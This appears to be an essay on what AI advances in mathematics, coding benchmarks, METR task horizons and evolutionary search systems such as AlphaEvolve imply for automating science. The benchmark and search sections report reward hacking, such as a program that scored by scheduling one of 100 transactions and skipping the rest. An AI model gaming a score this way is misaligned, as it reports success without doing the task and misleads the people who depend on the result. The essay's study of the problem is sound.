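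The half of Schneier's argument about known techniques has held up better, but it is less damaging than it sounds. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's model used a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics, in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. He also repeats the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If so, skilful reuse of tricks is a large part of expert research, and AI now does it across more fields than any one person can follow.

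Solutions to open problems used to be so scarce that a single one could make a mathematician's career, but they no longer are. Whether this means mathematical research is close to being automated depends on what mathematicians do besides solving open problems.

### What other sciences would add

A valid proof settles a mathematical question, but most sciences have no equivalent. Suppose 50 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 40 of 100 on an old one. The standard error of that 10-point difference, the amount by which chance would typically shift it, is about 7 points, so the new drug may be no better. Ten thousand agents reasoning about these 200 patients for 88 hours could not settle the question. Halving the error would take about 800 patients, and researchers would still have to wait to see whether they recovered. Even a clear result might not hold for older patients or a different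 dose.

AI advanced first in mathematics partly because the field has no noisy data or costly tests, and its answers can be checked conclusively. Success there is weak evidence about fields such as medicine, where researchers must decide what data to collect and when they have enough, but it is better evidence about work with the same structure as mathematics. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* is an attempt to find out how much of science has that structure, by mapping open problems held back only by a shortage of reasoning and computing. Each entry in the university's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* concerns a question for which the decisive evidence already exists, and has a way to verify an answer. The registry starts with a modest number of problems, and its organisers hope to add thousands. If AI solves many of them, the mathematics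 results will look less like a special case.

Views differ on how far the ability extends. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on the dangers of AI, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI itself. Both could be right, because a program can test whether a training method is faster a million times but can't test a wedding plan that way. Together, the two views describe something close to the science-first order, at least for the parts of research that a computer can score.

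### Choosing problems and building theories

People posed every problem in the table, most of them decades before AI solved them. People also wrote the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release, or at least the literature they came from. djbinder's list is also limited by design to questions that mathematicians were already discussing, so no result on it can show that AI is good at choosing what to ask.

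Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that a mathematician tries to solve a problem as part of a larger programme, but "these models don't have broader agendas." He identified this as the models' weakness. In the same article, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggested that mathematicians might spend more time setting directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas are deep.

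Definitions can be the hardest part of a mathematical discovery. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) gives a personal example. Bessis's second-best theorem is "shockingly easy to prove" and takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, but working them out was so exhausting that Bessis never submitted the paper. A system given the finished definitions and the statement might well have proved the theorem in minutes, and it would have been credited with the whole discovery in a count of solved problems. Borrowing from the geometer Bill Thurston, Bessis argues more broadly that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that theorems are only part of that.

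In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical application for any of the October results, but was confident that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value. That depends on someone absorbing the ideas, and Aaronson notes that an AI could do this too.

There are early signs that machines contribute to theory too. The October proof about the zeta function introduced a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set remain after those with certain factors are removed. Four other papers in the release build on the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had managed to understand the argument, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Leech and colleagues were less impressed by its originality,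 since the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. The Riemann proof may contain much more new theory. Tao had said in March that people prize the problem because solving it should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams considers the proof too long and too rough for anyone to judge yet whether it has ideas that other fields can use.

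Mathematics moderately supports the science-first view on solving set problems, but hardly supports it on the rest of a mathematician's work. Machines reached expert level at proving stated conjectures while the best public models still fell short of an employee's standard at office work, so at least that part of research did not require general competence. Nobody has shown the same for deciding which problems deserve years of work. If machines stay weak at this, that would favour the generality-first order, unless the judgement is much the same ability that a manager uses to decide which projects to fund. If mathematicians chose to spend years on a question posed by a machine, that would be much stronger evidence for the science-first view than another famous proof.

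## Reading coding results and task horizons

Software resembles mathematics in that a computer can check much of the work. But programmers have to do more than pass tests, because the people who maintain a program also want code that others can read and change. Much of the daily work of AI research is programming, and programming is also an ordinary profession, so an agent that gets better at it moves towards both automated research and general competence.

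### What coding agents finish

For a time, the standard test of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench problems screened by human reviewers. An agent receives a real project's code and a description of a fault, and edits the code. Hidden unit tests then check whether the fault is gone. Scores on SWE-bench climbed above 90% in 2026, but in February of that year OpenAI said that the Verified set had lost its value. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. This can happen when, for example, a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentioned.

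The tests can also be too lenient. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

In October the coding company Cognition addressed this by launching *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the official version of the program. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison of leading models. The drop from above 90% may come partly from harder tasks rather than the stricter standard, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone. In both benchmarks, people supply a working project and say what they want changed.

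Agents have also finished projects far larger than a benchmark problem. In 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a port of about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read with care, so the supervision must have relied heavily on automatic checks. A port suits such checks unusually well because the old program is a nearly complete specification of the new one, and software can feed both the same input and compare the outputs.

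*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, gives similar examples. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a giant game, all jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected. A C compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions, again has a published standard and a huge number of existing programs to test it on.

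In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced a project that checked code with proofs instead of tests. Unlike a test, which shows only that code works on the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

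Some of the new proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof did. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but the library could still compute a wrong answer. Someone has to decide which guarantees are worth having, and Anthropic and Theorem had chosen security before Claude began.

In all of this work, people supplied a goal and a way to tell whether the agent had reached it, and the agents did the long stretch of work in between. METR's task horizon is an attempt to measure how long that stretch can be.

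### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They graded each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person who has the right skills but has never seen the project. Their first set had 170 tasks, from choices that take seconds to projects that take about 30 hours.

| Human time | Example task |
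|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times, by writing code for graphics chips |

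METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they complete tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

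Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on each task and uses a program to score the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the task, and re-score those runs.

METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

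ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the human time *t* lowers it by the slope *β*, because the logarithm on the right is base 2. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The agent's 50% horizon is the value of *h* that best fits its results.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. On a 32-hour task, one doubling longer, its log-odds are −0.6 and its chance of success is about 35%. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Dividing 16 hours by 2^2.31 gives about 3.2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found much the same ratio in their data, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

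On the same curve, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Even the 80% figure deserves some caution, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and so can't fit high and low success rates independently. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR pointed out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved at very long tasks. If such an improvement lifted the 50% horizon to 20 hours and flattened the slope to 0.4, the 80% horizon would drop to 1.8 hours, even though the agent had not become worse at any task.

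A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many agents could divide them up. For long tasks, it wants work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

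The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is largely an average of tasks a model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. METR, which put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Retrying therefore helps less than the percentages suggest, because an agent that fails a task once will often keep failing it.

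A horizon also depends on whose completion time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own software problems to both contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three. METR therefore compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do, not someone who already knows the project.

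### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a month of working time (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

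METR revised the task set in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and updating 53 others (*Time Horizon 1.1*).

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | Revised estimate (minutes) | Confidence interval of revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
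| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The old model's estimate fell and the recent ones rose, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. None of these models had changed, and METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. So the estimated rate of progress depends partly on which tasks METR chooses.

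In March METR corrected a fitting error that had exaggerated recent models' horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The correction is probably also why Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 rather than January's 320.

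By May, METR could report only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had predicted this problem. It said it no longer seemed very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and expressed doubt that METR could build enough new tasks of the same kind to test this.

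METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported evidence on public models from a new set of tasks. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information for the main figures, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

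A task horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)), while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. Some press accounts of the November update compare 3.6 months with an earlier doubling time of four months, which matches January's figure for the trend since 2023, not the seven months in the original paper. On that comparison, progress was already fast and has barely sped up this year.

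*METR Time Horizons*, a post written in early 2026 soon after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It put growth at about tenfold a year and attributed it partly to reinforcement learning. Companies had been using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could raise the amount quickly by moving resources from other training. That source of growth runs out once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the total. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

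If the task horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a 40-hour working week to a working month in a little over two doublings, or about seven and a half months. It would reach a working month in 2027, well ahead of the range that Kwa and colleagues projected.

### How far to trust the number

The long end of the scale is based on very few human measurements. In January's set, 31 of the 228 tasks were of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the other 26. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. To replace them, METR would have to pay skilled people for a week per attempt, and many attempts would fail. Even in the original set, only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at one large group of tasks succeeded.

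Those failures matter because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If only the fastest people finish a hard task, their average time understates its length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

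The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. With a doubling every 3.6 months, even a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The trend would change only if the error factor varied with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

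Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's more basic assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. When they let the line bend, it was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

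To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and used four groups at a time to predict results on the fifth. The curves were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures, mostly because they improved predictions for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two approaches give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the criticism barely changes recent figures. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of how strong systems are on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

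The more serious warning in their paper is about tasks longer than those they analysed, which stop at about 30 hours. The November figure of a working week is already past that limit. For these longer tasks, the relation between human time and difficulty may change. A two-week task may be only slightly harder for an agent than a two-day one because it contains more of the same work, in which case horizons could grow quickly with little new ability. Or two-week projects may require planning that shorter ones don't, in which case horizons would stall.

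We can't tell from the past trend which of these will happen. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the January data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A seven-month projection from the November figure is a modest extrapolation, but a date for year-long tasks depends mostly on the choice of curve.

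Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau. This is fairly good evidence that agents' gains extend beyond tidy exercises, although a program could still score all of these tasks.

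Changing the grader makes more difference. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The rejected SWE-bench changes show why, since code can pass the tests and still be something nobody wants to maintain.

METR has also found exponential growth in other domains, though with horizons of very different lengths. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for the AI publication Transformer, doesn't accept this as independent confirmation. Many of the human completion times in those domains are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and Witkin says the leading companies train their models aggressively for all of them. If the measurements share the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence of the trend.

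Witkin's point about training is probably the most relevant to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

### What a long horizon means for research

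Erdil and Barnett had argued that automated research would be held back partly by AI's limited ability to complete complex, long-running projects. On software tasks with a clear goal, the length of work AI can complete has grown quickly, from an hour in early 2025 to about a week in late 2026. Office work requires this ability as much as research does, so its growth brings both automated research and general competence closer, but provides little evidence about which will arrive first.

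Researchers who know what they want built already benefit from AI. Someone with an idea for an AI training method can hand over the week of programming needed to try it. A physicist can do the same for a simulation, and a biologist for image-processing software. AI could do nearly all of these well-specified tasks while people still chose the questions and judged the results.

The METR tasks give an agent everything it needs at the start. A week-long research project usually builds on months of earlier attempts, and some of what the researcher learned from them was never written down. The goal may also turn out to be wrong halfway through. A programmer who sets out to make a tool 30 times faster is finished once it runs that fast, but a scientist may get a clean result and then realise that the experiment answered the wrong question. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software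 Tasks* argues that the most important question about any month-long task is whether it has a test oracle, a reliable way to check the answer. The review predicts that, within five years, AI will succeed at least half the time on month-long tasks that have one.

An agent with a given task horizon can be a valuable assistant or close to useless, depending on whether something catches its mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps, each building on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 80% of the time. If nothing catches its mistakes, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a test flags every failure, a person needs to step in about twice, and the project gets finished.

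METR's own conclusions are consistent with this. METR (2026) examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off, but the conclusion fits other evidence. Models did worse than people on the new tasks in the November update that require judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

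The coding record only slightly supports the science-first view. Agents can take over much of the engineering in AI research, while Hong still finds them below an employee's standard at other work. But engineering is the part of research most like a programmer's ordinary job, and even in engineering the best model met FrontierCode's standard less than half the time. Comparing open-ended research with office work would be more informative, but the tasks would have to be similarly difficult, and the time they take people may be a poor measure of that. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, how long a task takes a person is a weak guide to whether AI can do it.

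## Judging discoveries made by search against an automatic score

Some problems come with a score that shows which of two imperfect answers is better, whereas a proof checker can only accept or reject a proof. Evolutionary search with a language model uses such a score to improve an answer in small steps without human supervision. By May 2025 it had set mathematical records and sped up Google's computers, using models far weaker than those of late 2026. If such a simple method can make discoveries with a weak model, perhaps AI can automate science without becoming competent at much else.

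### How the search works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the search goes like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a scoring function, which runs a program and returns a number.
2. Software picks a program from a store of past attempts, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
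3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, adds any advice from the person, and asks a language model for an edit.
4. It applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds the new program to the store and returns to step 2.

A toy problem shows how scores rise. The task is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 9 as possible so that no three are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. A program scores one point for each number it returns, or 0 in total if any three are evenly spaced.

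| Round | Proposed program | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Return 1 and 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Return every odd number | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 |
| 1 | Return every power of 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 2 | Count up from 1, keeping each number that fits | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Start with the powers of 2, then count down from 9, adding each number that fits | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9 | 5 |

The round 3 program combines the powers of 2 with the idea of adding whatever fits. That idea had only tied for the lead in round 2, which is why the store keeps a variety of programs rather than just the current leader. Five is the highest possible score, but nothing in the loop can show this, so the search would continue for six. Similarly, a record set by AlphaEvolve is the best known answer but may not be the best possible one.

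This puzzle has only 512 possible sets, so a computer could try them all. Harder problems have far too many, and a call to a language model takes much longer than testing one candidate. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, therefore mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that do the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the model can thus produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

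### Records, and who broke them

Google DeepMind first showed the method in 2023 with FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from the model. Its main result concerned cap sets, a many-dimensional relative of the toy problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found that result. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. It also gets better results from a better language model, which FunSearch did not.

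Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Other systems have since improved on many of its records.

| Problem | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4×4 complex matrices (lower is better) | 49 | 48 | 48, without complex numbers |
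| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.5029 |

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, and the saving compounds because larger matrices can also be cut into blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, using AlphaEvolve's method at five levels of blocks takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either didn't work on blocks or worked only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

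AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers even when the matrices had none. Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a symmetry that turned it into a method using only ordinary fractions. The new version still uses 48 multiplications but works in many more settings.

A kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as when six coins fit around a seventh on a table. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 balls for about 40 years, until a mathematician found one with 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve then found one with 593, a much smaller improvement.

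The jump to 604 came from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners post solutions, compete on a public leaderboard and discuss what they have tried. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report that agents there set records on 11 of 15 problems between March and May 2026, and that AlphaEvolve had held nine of the old records. The achievements vary widely. One record, for packing 21 circles in a rectangle, improved only in the seventh decimal place, and the team chose a problem about prime numbers partly because people already knew much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's. SimpleTES, a system that can run on a freely available model, holds the overlap record in the table.

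Search against a score can also stall. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, easily matched the known record of 840 for the kissing number in 12 dimensions but couldn't beat it. By 2026 mathematicians were analysing an arrangement of 841 spheres, according to papers cited in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026).

Google's engineering results matter more in practice. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. If a job would use a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing power and *m* of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this priority:

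priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The rule gives −3 to a machine on which the job would use half the processing power and half the memory. It gives about −10 to one on which the job would use 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory, because that would leave memory that hardly any other job could use. The rule replaced one already in use and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

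AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small and heavily used program, for training Google's Gemini models. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' settings, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The work took days instead of months. AlphaEvolve made another kernel 32% faster. It also simplified a chip circuit, but this was less impressive because tools used later in the design process caught the same redundancy on their own.

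### What the 67-problem study found

Georgiev and colleagues gave the most candid account of AlphaEvolve's limits, because they reported its failures as well as its successes. Across 67 problems, the system rediscovered the best known construction in most cases, improved on it in several and failed to match it in others. They concluded that it excels at results that were within reach of current mathematics but undiscovered because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

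Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and beating the published bound on one simple problem cost only a few dollars in model calls. But AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, the aim was to delete as many points as possible from a grid of *q*² points while preserving a certain pattern of lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve deleted roughly *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that about *q*^1.5 was possible, which is far more for large *q*, it soon found ways to delete that many. They hadn't explained how, so the target itself was a useful hint, but no one can give such a hint with confidence for a problem nobody has solved.

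The study also used AlphaEvolve to find patterns that hold for every size of a problem. For one problem in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the reasoning model Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

### Cheaper and freer successors

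The method has spread quickly. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reported in July that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script, with no store of competing programs, that broke ten records for $28.

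Comparisons between search systems are unreliable because results depend on luck and budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the method that came last on a single run came first when each method could keep the best of its 40 runs. A new system that beats AlphaEvolve's published figure may have done so only because it had more attempts.

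*AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that the language model in AlphaEvolve only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed. Some of AlphaEvolve's successors give the model more freedom by letting a coding agent run the search itself.

### Scientific software as a scored task

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) searches for programs that analyse data or make forecasts. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in 2026. ERA arranges programs in a tree, where each program branches from the one it modifies. It can return to an older branch when the current one stops improving, and it can take ideas from research papers. The team developed ERA on 16 practice contests from the data-science site Kaggle and tested it on six scientific tasks.

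One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's methods leave a pattern in the data that the software must remove without erasing real biological differences. A public benchmark averages 13 measures of how well a method does this. ERA's best program scored 14% higher than the best published method, and 40 of its 87 programs outscored every method on the leaderboard. The team ran the search on separate data, so the programs had not simply been fitted to the benchmark's cells.

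ERA's winning program joined two published methods. Of 55 programs that deliberately combined existing approaches, 29 beat every entry on the leaderboard. One of 12 programs based on ideas from AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses, did the same. The samples are small, but the results fit Georgiev and colleagues' finding in mathematics that search does best with combinations of known ideas.

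Another task was to forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19. ERA's average error was 26, against 29 for an official forecast that combines those of dozens of expert teams. At each step ERA used only earlier data, but it made its forecasts after the outcomes were known. The other tasks included labelling satellite images, predicting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain and calculating difficult integrals.

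The error score for the forecasts penalises overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that admissions will be between 90 and 110, and the true number is 115. The penalty is the width of the range, 20, plus ten times the miss of 5, or 70 in total. With a more cautious range of 80 to 120, the penalty would have been 40. The full score combines penalties like these for ranges with different probabilities. Statisticians had to work out how to reward honest uncertainty before ERA could optimise forecasts against such a score.

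### When the score is wrong or missing

Evolutionary search is prone to reward hacking too. If the person scoring the toy problem forgot to check that every number is at most 9, a program could return 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and outscore every valid answer.

Oved and colleagues came across a real case in one of their tasks, which was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. The highest-scoring program got 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99. The scoring function checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. A subtler program dropped about 45 transactions from one of the three workloads, and its score of 4,973 could easily have been mistaken for an ordinary improvement.

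Only two of the 40 runs behind the top score used the extreme trick. But a search keeps its best result, so a single run that cheats can set the top score, and adding runs makes it more likely that at least one will cheat. If 5% of runs find a loophole, the chance that at least one of 40 does is 87%.

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for example when the scoring function tested only at certain points a condition that should have held everywhere. On EinsteinArena, the kissing-number problem needed such precision that the organisers raised their checks to 80 digits. Mathematicians can usually repair such flaws in a score because they have an exact definition to check it against. Biologists have no exact definition of a good correction to single-cell data, so a program could do well on all 13 measures and still remove something that matters.

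Engineers can also limit what a program is allowed to change. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not crash anything. A proof gives a stronger guarantee. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) presented improved algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes on quantum computers. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), some operations became up to 290 times more efficient, and Lean proofs showed that the new algorithms were still correct.

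Many sciences have no quick, automatic way to score a candidate solution. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), the method works only when a program can express the solution and a computer can reliably measure its quality. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments. Suppose a search needs to test 5,000 candidate drugs, each for two weeks in a cell culture. A laboratory that can test 50 at a time would need almost four years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a biomedical test often gives only part of the answer, so the laboratory might still not identify the best drug.

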